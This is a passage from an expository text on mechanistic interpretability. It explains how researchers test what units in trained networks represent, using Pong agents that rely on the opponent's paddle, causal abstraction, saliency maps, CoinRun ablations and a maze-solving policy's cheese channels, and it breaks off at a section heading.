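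One such screen would be enough if the researcher knew that the unit had the form h = b + c(b − o), because she could then work out c. The three units have c equal to 0, −1 and −1/2, and every other value of c gives the same activation whenever b = o. But a fourth agent might instead use the greater of the two heights, h = max(b, o), which is also 0.8 when b is 0.8 and o is 0.1. To distinguish it from the ball agent, the researcher also needs a screen with a low ball and a high opponent. All these agents would have earned the same reward in training, so a good score doesn't show which of them training produced. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained did come to rely on the opponent.

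### Could the causal role be the meaning?

Someone who accepts conceptual role semantics might object that the argument wrongly separates a unit's meaning from its causal role. On this view, the meaning consists of the causal role, so if interventions reveal the causal role, they also reveal the meaning.

But that role also includes what normally produces the activation, and clamping reveals only the activation's effects. Geiger and colleagues also assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask only what the parts in between represent. In Pong, we have to know which pixels show the ball and which show the opponent before we can ask whether the unit follows the ball or the opponent.

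A stricter version would count only the downstream effects, so all three units would mean the same thing, roughly "move to this height". This view is coherent and suits units that work like commands. But someone who holds it would still need the same decorrelated screens to predict which agent will fail when the opponent stops following the ball, even though they wouldn't count the answer as part of the unit's meaning.

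### Matching a network to a labelled algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and checks whether the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way. Even if they do, the variables' names may not describe what the network's activations mean.

For Pong, the algorithm might have a variable T, the ball's height, and a rule to move up when T is above the agent's paddle. The test uses a pair of screens called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source to get T, then runs it on the base with that value of T and records the action. The researcher then does the same in the network, copying the unit's activation from the source run into the base run. This is ordinary patching, called an interchange intervention in this setting. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which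 the two actions agree.

All three agents have an accuracy of 100 percent on pairs of ordinary Pong screens, and they would also have it if the researcher had defined T as the height of the opponent's paddle. The researcher chose the name "ball height", and the test can check that name only on inputs where the rival definitions of T give different values. With sources such as b = 0.8 and o = 0.1, the accuracy of "ball height" drops for the opponent and average agents but not for the ball agent.

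A good match may also leave open where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't determine this. Locating the variables requires an alignment, which assigns each variable its own group of units and specifies how the units' activations translate into the variable's values.

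Networks often spread information across many units, so individual units may not match variables neatly. Distributed alignment search therefore first transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, the alignment map φ. The researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, copies some of the resulting coordinates from source to base, reverses φ, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or other linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

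### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction the test becomes trivial. For any algorithm that performs a task and any network that solves it, some alignment map makes them match perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for screens with a finite number of pixels and colours.
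- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and each layer has at least one unit to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The perfect match covers interventions that copy values from real inputs, including inputs to runs the researcher has already altered, but not interventions that set arbitrary values.

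The theorem holds because every input produces a unique pattern in each layer, so a sufficiently complicated φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's variable and store the result in one coordinate. When the researcher swaps that coordinate and reverses φ, the map can turn each combination of swapped and unswapped coordinates into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. φ then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

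The second assumption may fail in small policies. A ReLU layer sets every negative total to zero, so two different screens can produce identical activations. But the experiments suggest that the problem can occur even when some of the assumptions fail.

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to make the comparison that Geiger and colleagues' circuit makes with shapes and faces. They tested an algorithm that checks each pair of objects and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two intermediate results are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference disappeared. The most complex maps also achieved over 80 percent accuracy on networks with random weights. Guessing between the two possible answers would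 be right about half the time, but an untrained network shouldn't match the algorithm at all.

In the language-model experiments, the models had to choose the correct one of two names to finish a sentence, as in Makelov and colleagues' test of GPT-2 Small. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training.

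If a model can't do the task, a perfect match with an algorithm is not credible evidence that the model uses that algorithm. A researcher can check whether the match holds on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In the object-matching task, accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects in full never rose much above 50 percent with any of the maps, probably because even the non-linear ones weren't flexible enough.

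### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to restrict φ to linear maps. In the largest language model, linear maps approached a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement, as we would expect if the test detected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

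Geiger and colleagues accept that even an elaborate map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over the behaviour it covers. But they deny that such a map always explains much. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works probably won't.

They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child has an internal state that represents sameness in general, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state represents sameness only within a limited domain, at best. The equivalent test for Pong is to train the map on ordinary rallies and test it, without retraining, on screens where the opponent no longer follows the ball.

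Restricting φ to linear functions isn't enough on its own. Suppose the opponent agent has a second unit, k = b, which the later layers ignore. Its moves still depend only on h = o. A researcher uses a map with two coordinates, k and h − k, which is linear and reversible. Copying the first coordinate from the source and keeping the second from the base gives

new h = (b in the source) + (o in the base) − (b in the base)

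On an ordinary base screen, o and b are equal and cancel, so the new h is exactly the source's ball height. With b = 0.8 and o = 0.1 in the source, the agent moves up, just as the ball agent would. The opponent agent now passes the test for "ball height", even though the source was chosen to make it fail. It passes because the map takes information about the ball from a unit the agent ignores and writes it into the unit the agent uses.

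The misleading result disappears if the two heights also differ in the base. Suppose the base has b = 0.8 and o = 0.1, and the source's ball is at 0.8. The new h is 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the agent moves down although the algorithm predicts up. Patching k alone would also have revealed the problem, because doing so has no effect on the action.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure in language models. In its thought experiment, an added neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that swapping a man for a woman changes "is" to "are". The test would suggest that the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb, which it doesn't.

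They call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with a second, causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They found such features with linear maps in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and argue that even rotations can produce them. Makelov and colleagues' toy network had a similar fault, but its steering direction was inactive on natural inputs. A parasite feature's steering direction is active in normal use, so recording its activity without intervening wouldn't reveal the problem.

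### Training a subspace to fit a description

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) replace the full algorithm with a semantic program, in which the researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and gives a rule for how an intervention should change them.

In one example, a language model must choose the colour of coconuts from four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the right answer is the second option, C. The program consists of the list of labels and a rule that takes the answer's position from the source question. If the right answer to the source question is the fourth option, the patched model should answer A. Training searches for a small subspace, a set of directions in one layer, that produces such changes when the researcher copies its contents from one question to another. The targets come from the model's own answer probabilities, so the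 researcher doesn't need an answer key.

Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that edits the subspace to produce an answer the researcher chooses, without using a source question. In a multiple-choice task, it produced the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time on new requests. The same kind of controller succeeded 34.2 percent of the time in a random subspace of the same size, so the choice of subspace matters. But it succeeded 83.9 percent of the time in a subspace made from the layer's principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Nobody had trained those directions to carry the answer's position. Steering a variable through a subspace is therefore weak evidence that the subspace represents that variable.

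We would expect this from the formal argument. The controller calculates its edit from the requested answer and the model's current answer, so its success is mainly evidence about g, the route from the subspace to the output. Copying a value from another question can provide evidence about h, because the copied value depends on that question's content.

Muratore and Mathis changed the labels of the options after training the subspaces. When the source used digits and the base used the original labels, the patched model chose the source's position in 92.4 to 95.8 percent of pairs, so the subspaces carry something close to a position that doesn't depend on the source's labels. When the base used digits, the model chose the source's position in only 45.3 to 49.3 percent of pairs, although it could answer 95 percent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model apparently also relies on something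 else when the options are labelled with digits.

Another experiment helps show whether a subspace carries the position of the correct option or of the option the model is about to choose. These positions differ only when the model is wrong, so only its mistakes can distinguish them. In 111 pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. A subspace trained on the model's own probabilities passed on the wrong choice in 85.9 percent of these pairs, as we might expect from its training. But a subspace trained on the correct answers also passed on the wrong choice in 72.1 percent. "The option the model is about to choose" therefore seems the better label for both subspaces.

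Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that other subspaces may satisfy the same program, and that a subspace that satisfies it may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent. A program's success shows that intervening on the subspace can change answers as described. The description becomes a well-supported label only after tests in which rival descriptions predict different results.

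### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Researchers sometimes name a part after the behaviour that stops when they remove it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a system whose workings engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) would still start.

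Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. By the logic of the experiment, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may need an operation while starting up that the others don't. The causal finding is correct for the three games tested, but the label is unlikely to hold for a fourth. A Pong unit that is necessary for upward moves could similarly be part of a calculation that the policy needs only for those moves.

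Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors without removing any, and this was no more reliable. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting that brightness. They suspect that the activity and the brightness both changed between stages of the game. Observation can mislead in this way unless the experimenter varies the candidate causes separately. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as a piece of arithmetic.

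The processor experiment shows that naming a part after the behaviour it affects can describe the part poorly, even when researchers have full access to the system and have removed each part individually. However, a processor is not a trained network, and its transistors may not represent anything about a game.

### Features without a human name

Researchers could write down a label for every unit discussed so far. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that this may not always be possible, because a language model might represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

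Designating a feature is different from interpreting it. To designate a feature, researchers need only a reliable way to locate, measure and change it. They could then establish how it affects behaviour without being able to say what it represents. For example, neuron 54 in Norton's Pong agent is a designated feature whose interpretation is doubtful, although nothing suggests that its meaning is beyond human concepts.

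Part of their case is mathematical. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, there are more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are descriptions people could write, because every description is finite. A real network stores its activations with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N ways to divide them. In principle, a list of the states in one group could describe each division, but most of these lists would be far too long to use.

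This establishes very little about trained networks because, as Pierucci and colleagues say, most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in a network's computation. They leave open the empirical question of whether a model uses any divisions that lie outside human concepts. Their stronger point is that most methods start from a property people can already name, such as truthfulness or sentiment, so researchers would tend to find familiar concepts even if unfamiliar ones were common.

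Researchers would look for features that they can locate repeatedly, that have specific effects when altered, and whose labels remain weak or unstable. A weak or unstable label is hard to interpret because the unit may respond to several unrelated things, or the researcher may never have tested the right property.

In a game as small as Pong, a researcher can understand a unit without having a name for what it represents. The average agent's unit has no everyday name, but (b + o)/2 describes it exactly. If a unit combined the positions and speeds in a more complicated way, a researcher could vary each of them separately, record the unit's responses in a table, and use the table to predict what the unit does on new screens.

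## Tests of what a feature tracks

If a unit in a Pong policy tracks the ball's height, its activation should follow the ball even when the opponent's paddle is at a different height. Researchers can test this to check whether the unit tracks the paddle instead, and they can use other tests to rule out other meanings. Any of these tests can mislead, so it matters which ones a label has passed.

### Decoding with controls

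AtariARI, a tool released in 2019, lists which memory locations hold which variables in 22 Atari games, so researchers can label screens for a probe without marking the ball's position by hand. But the memory doesn't always match the screen. In Atari Pong, the ball flickers, so the memory may give its position on a frame where the policy can't see it.

The researcher should test the probe on whole games held out from its training. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a probe that had memorised its training frames would also do well on new frames from the same rallies. In a game with many levels, the researcher should hold out whole levels too, because a probe could otherwise learn that a certain background goes with a certain position.

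A flexible probe may also compute much of the feature itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks, which they designed for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. An equivalent for Pong would divide the screen into 100 cells, assign each cell a random height, and train the probe to predict the height assigned to the ball's cell. Suppose a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.95 for the real height and 0.10 for the random one, while a large nonlinear probe reaches 0.98 and 0.90. The linear probe has the lower score for the real height, but its result is better evidence that the height is easy to read from the network's activations.

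Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a probe's score comes from just passing the screen through layers of units. In Pong, this can account for nearly all of the score, since weighted sums of the outputs of Norton's random encoders predicted the positions well. A high R² for a trained network is therefore not evidence that training taught it to locate the ball.

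A probe can pass all these controls by reading the height of the opponent's paddle, because the ball and the paddle still move together in held-out games.

### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Researchers often form ideas about what a policy uses by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect its output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and measured how much the action logits changed:

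saliency = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the logits)

If blurring a region changes the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), the region's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the computer opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the agent prepared this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the game's predictability, so it hardly needed to attend to the ball.

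The map also fits other explanations. The agent had a memory and the blur affected only the current frame, so the agent could have used the ball's position from earlier frames. Or it could have worked out the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Blurring one of them would then change little, just as ablating one of two redundant units can have no effect.

An object that the map does highlight is no easier to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play, but the agents failed when the opponent was hidden. The maps show that changing the ball's pixels affects the action, but not what the agent uses the ball for. The agent might take the ball's horizontal position from the ball itself and its height from the opponent's paddle.

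Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a form that an experiment could refute, by naming the salient objects, the representation that the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that should result.

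Atrey and colleagues then tested three popular or plausible claims by changing the game's state and having it draw the new screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and researchers often say that trained agents aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The saliency map did highlight a tunnel. But when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed with its location, so the presence of a tunnel alone didn't explain the map. This weakens the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels but doesn't rule out that it does, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

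The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with other numbers reduced the agent's reward, typically because it died earlier, but hardly changed the score's saliency. Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the agent, but moving them closer or farther away barely changed their saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish them.

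### Separating the ball from the opponent

In Pong, the most important hypothesis to test is that the agent relies on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 0.996. Their rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

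A correlation of 0.996 leaves 0.8 percent of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, a prediction based on the opponent's paddle will typically be wrong by about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centres it on the predicted height will usually hit the ball. The correlation may be lower when a good agent plays, because the opponent misses more often, and its paddle is at a different height from the ball whenever it misses.

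Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem through an agent whose decisions they could read, because it used a decision tree to choose its moves from a list of objects and the relations between them. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the ball's flickering made the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue. After they removed the opponent from the agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent scored 17.5 on average in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Pong can therefore be played without seeing the opponent, so the other agents failed because of what they had learned.

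Hiding the opponent is a drastic change, however, and a network that has never seen a screen with one paddle might fail for reasons unrelated to the ball's height. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a subtler test that kept the opponent visible. Whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, their program overwrote the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value, so the opponent stood still after each of its shots. Any single frame still looked like Pong.

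They tested agents trained with six algorithms, and people who had practised ordinary Pong for 10 to 15 minutes. The scores for the agents are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

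Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. Human players lost in both versions but did no worse in the altered one, so it doesn't seem to be harder. The sixth agent, IMPALA, had scores close enough in the two versions that the difference could be due to chance. It also used a different network from the others, so we can't tell whether the network or the training method explains this. Pong agents often rely on the opponent, but a researcher has to test a particular agent to know whether it does.

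Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, kept the training algorithm the same and changed what the agent saw. They also tested most of the agents with the opponent hidden:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects without the background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
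| Plain white boxes for objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate grid for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of the objects' properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All four agents that saw objects without a background kept their perfect scores when the opponent was hidden, so they could find the ball without it. But three of them did much worse when the opponent was visible and stood still, a problem that hiding the opponent would not have revealed. An agent that combines the two cues would behave this way, because it can use the ball alone when the opponent is absent but is misled by an opponent in the wrong place. Part of the drop could also come from unfamiliar rallies, and the scores of these agents varied widely.

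The size of the effect also differs between studies, so it is not a fixed property of the game. When Delfosse and colleagues tested agents against a motionless opponent, the score of the agent that saw objects without the background fell from 18 to 12, compared with 21 to 20 here. An agent that saw the ordinary screen scored −15 against that opponent, compared with −4.4 here. Both studies found a large drop for ordinary screens.

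Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already suspected that agents use the opponent as a cue. They built their own version of Pong and trained agents against an opponent that always followed the ball. These agents often won, but they did no better than random against a person or against an opponent that moved randomly while the ball travelled away from it. The new opponents also created new situations, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents relied on the paddle's position. That explanation became more likely when they tripled the ball's diameter and an agent with the same network learned to compete with a person. Their original small ball and Atari's flickering ball were both hard to see, which would make the opponent's paddle especially useful as a cue.

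These experiments test the whole policy, but the same kinds of screens can test a single unit. The researcher places the ball and the opponent at five heights each, in every combination, and records the unit's activation h on the resulting 25 screens. The next step is to fit

h = constant + β₁ × (ball's height) + β₂ × (opponent's height)

A unit that tracks only the ball has a β₂ of zero, and a unit that tracks only the opponent has a β₁ of zero. The two heights are uncorrelated on the 25 screens, so the researcher can estimate both effects.

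The researcher should change only the intended property. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it alters something else that matters. For example, a Pong policy sees four frames at once, so moving the ball in the last frame alone would also change its apparent speed and direction. Moving it by the same amount in all four frames avoids this.

### Selectivity

The label "ball's height" also implies that the unit ignores everything else and responds wherever the ball is. To test this, a researcher must vary the ball's horizontal position, its direction, the agent's paddle and the displayed score while keeping the ball's height the same. The researcher must also change the ball's height in many situations, including when the ball is travelling away. If the unit follows the height only when the ball is approaching, "height of an approaching ball" is a better label.

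A researcher who looks only at the screens that activate a unit most strongly can miss both kinds of failure. Suppose a channel labeled "obstacle" responds on 100 screens, 90 of which contain an obstacle, so it looks selective. But if 300 of the tested screens contain an obstacle, the channel detects only 30 percent of them. It may respond only to obstacles against a dark background, which the researcher wouldn't notice without checking screens where it doesn't respond.

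In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied both requirements to short descriptions GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron responded to all the text its description covered and to nothing else. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles the descriptions implied.

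The label given to a feature can be too narrow. In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers found a feature in one trained network that responded strongly to coins, but it also responded to a white square in the top left of the screen, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed. Later layers may distinguish the two responses by their positions on the grid, since coins never appear in the left half of the screen. The label "coin" is therefore accurate for only part of the screen.

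No selectivity test can cover every property. A unit that responds to none of the ten properties a researcher varied may still respond to an eleventh, so researchers should report which properties they varied and over what range.

### Making an agent ignore one kind of object

An ablation is more informative about meaning if the label predicts which mistakes will follow. The researchers who studied CoinRun in 2020 tested their labels in this way. The agent has to avoid stationary buzzsaws and moving enemies, and they had found directions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers that seemed to detect these objects. They edited the next layer's weights to make it ignore one direction at a time. If a is the list of channel activations at one grid position and v is the direction, the edited layer behaves as though it received

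a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

This removes the part of a along v. Each direction lay mostly along a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as setting that channel to zero on every screen.

The researchers then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by the object that the agent had hit:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
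|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The first edit made failures caused by buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the others almost unchanged. General damage to the network, or removing a feature that represented danger of any kind, would have increased the other failures too. The total failure rate alone would not have ruled out either explanation.

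The second edit was less selective. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. Enemies can turn, so the agent may have missed an enemy moving left that turned before the collision. The activation direction may also carry some information about enemies moving right. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

The edits also removed only part of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed because of them on 32.20 percent of levels. The edit therefore produced about 39 percent of the increase in these failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Repeated editing reached around 50 percent without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

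Even a selective pattern of failures doesn't show exactly what activates a feature. A buzzsaw detector could respond to any grey, round shape and still produce these results if buzzsaws were usually the only such shapes in the game. The researchers found one frame where the network apparently misidentified the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. The network's estimate of the chance of success fell briefly from 94 to 85 percent. Placing other grey shapes in the game would test whether the detector responds to them too.

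The variety of the training levels also seems to affect how well features can be labelled. Two researchers judged features from networks trained on different numbers of levels, and on average found 20 percent interpretable with 100 levels and 84 percent with 100,000. The judgements were subjective and varied widely, and the researchers treat them as illustrative. The pattern makes sense, though, because varied levels separate objects that would otherwise always appear together. Ordinary Pong lacks this variety because it has one layout and one opponent.

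### A protocol for "this unit tracks the ball's height"

Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's paddle is at 0.3, and the ball is moving horizontally towards it. A researcher wants to know whether a unit represents the ball's current height or one of five alternatives, including the average from the three-agent example and the height at which the ball will reach the agent's paddle.

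The first four tests each make one change to the starting screen and record the unit's value without altering it. The last test fixes the unit at 0.4 while the agent's paddle is at 0.8 and records which way the policy moves the paddle. For simplicity, the units use the same scale as the heights, and the command unit is either 0 or 1.

| What the unit represents | Ball raised to 0.8 | Opponent raised to 0.8 | Agent's paddle raised to 0.7 | Ball now rising, same position | Unit fixed at 0.4 |
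|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's height | rises by 0.3 | no change | no change | no change | down |
| Opponent's height | no change | rises by 0.3 | no change | no change | down |
| Average of the two | rises by 0.15 | rises by 0.15 | no change | no change | down |
| Height where the ball will arrive | rises by 0.3 | no change | no change | rises | down |
| Gap from the agent's paddle up to the ball | rises by 0.3 | no change | falls to 0 | no change | up |
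| Command to move up | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | falls to 0 | stays at 1 | up |

Each meaning predicts a different row of results, but no single test distinguishes them all. Fixing the unit at 0.4 distinguishes a target height from a gap or a command, but gives the same result for the first four meanings. Moving the ball and the opponent separately distinguishes the first three meanings, but not the ball's current height from its arrival height. The predictions in the last column assume that the policy uses the unit.

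The researcher should write down the predictions and the acceptable margins before running the five tests, and afterwards repeat the tests at other heights, with the ball at different distances and travelling in both directions. Repeating them could reveal a unit that follows the ball only near the middle of the screen, or one that represents the greater of the two heights. A reading of 0 from a single ReLU unit needs particular care, because any negative total also gives 0.

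The label also predicts which shots the policy will miss when the unit is fixed. If this unit alone supplies the target, fixing it at 0.5 for a whole game should keep the paddle near the middle, so the policy should return balls that arrive there and miss those near the top and bottom. But this test can't distinguish the ball's height from the opponent's.

The unit might still respond unusually to the edited screens because such combinations never appeared in training. In ordinary games, the ball passes the opponent's paddle each time the policy wins a point, and for a few frames the two are at clearly different heights. As a check, the researcher can compare the unit's activation on these frames with the predictions of the equation fitted to the edited screens. The ball is always travelling away from the policy's paddle on these frames, so the edited screens used in the comparison should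 also show it travelling away.

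## The maze policy and its cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They looked for channels whose activations followed the cheese's position, then changed those activations and watched where the mouse went. This gave them both observational and interventional evidence about the same activations. The results are good evidence that a few channels carry the cheese's position. They are weaker evidence about what counts as "cheese" for this network, or whether the channels are more like a belief or a motive.

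### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The network, which Langosco and colleagues trained for an earlier study, has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a 64 by 64 colour image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right or does nothing. It has no memory. The mazes fit on a 25 by 25 grid and have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

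During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so a policy could do well by heading for the top right and looking for cheese only once it got there. The cheese and the top-right corner were nearly interchangeable as destinations, much as the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly interchangeable cues in Pong.

When the cheese can be anywhere, the policy goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the point where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the top-right corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The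 straight-line effect is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls, and the researchers were less confident that this distance influences the policy.

### Eleven channels chosen by eye

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese within a maze, the positive values moved with it. They looked through the other channels and found ten more that visibly did the same.

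This is evidence that the channels track the cheese. The cheese moved out of its usual corner while the walls stayed the same, so the channels can't simply be marking the corner or a pattern in the walls. But the channels were chosen by eye, with no threshold for how closely a channel must follow the cheese and no measurement of how often the channels respond where there is no cheese.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in a forum post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, report that Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's tendency to seek the cheese, and seemed to change nothing else about its behaviour. We would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry much the same information.

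### Borrowing activations from another maze

The main test replaced the activations of all eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the policy's behavior, however different the walls are. If the other maze has its cheese elsewhere, the policy should act as if the cheese were at that location.

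Mini and colleagues tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most likely action changed in 40 percent of cases when the donor maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

The choice of donor mazes makes this result informative about meaning as well as cause. Both sets of donors had new walls, but only one set had the cheese in the matching position. The 29-point gap is therefore evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that later layers use it to choose a move.

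The channels could locate the cheese and still produce a rate of only 40 percent, because moving the cheese often leaves the best move at the decision square unchanged, and the policy ignores some cheese anyway. A fair comparison would be how often the likeliest action changes when the researchers move the real cheese to the donor's position.

The 11 percent is more of a problem for the label, since it should be zero if the channels carry nothing else that matters. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also affect the policy weakly through other factors, which could include the walls or the mouse's own position. Some of the 11 percent could also come from the patch itself, which combines eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another. Even a slight disturbance could reverse the order of two actions that are almost equally likely.

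The researchers also measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. As a control, they patched eleven other channels chosen at random:

| Channels patched | Donor's cheese in the same place | Donor's cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Where the donor's cheese was made little difference when the other channels were patched, so not just any eleven channels would show an effect of its position. The first row supports the label less, because even when the cheese positions matched, patching the cheese channels changed the probabilities 70 percent as much as when they didn't, and more than patching the other channels did.

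Turner found these numbers a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right. The researchers suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects in general. They also note that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. The second explanation is plausible, because in most corridors the next move doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Still, the figures fit the label "mostly the cheese's position" better than "the cheese's position".

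### Moving the target with one number

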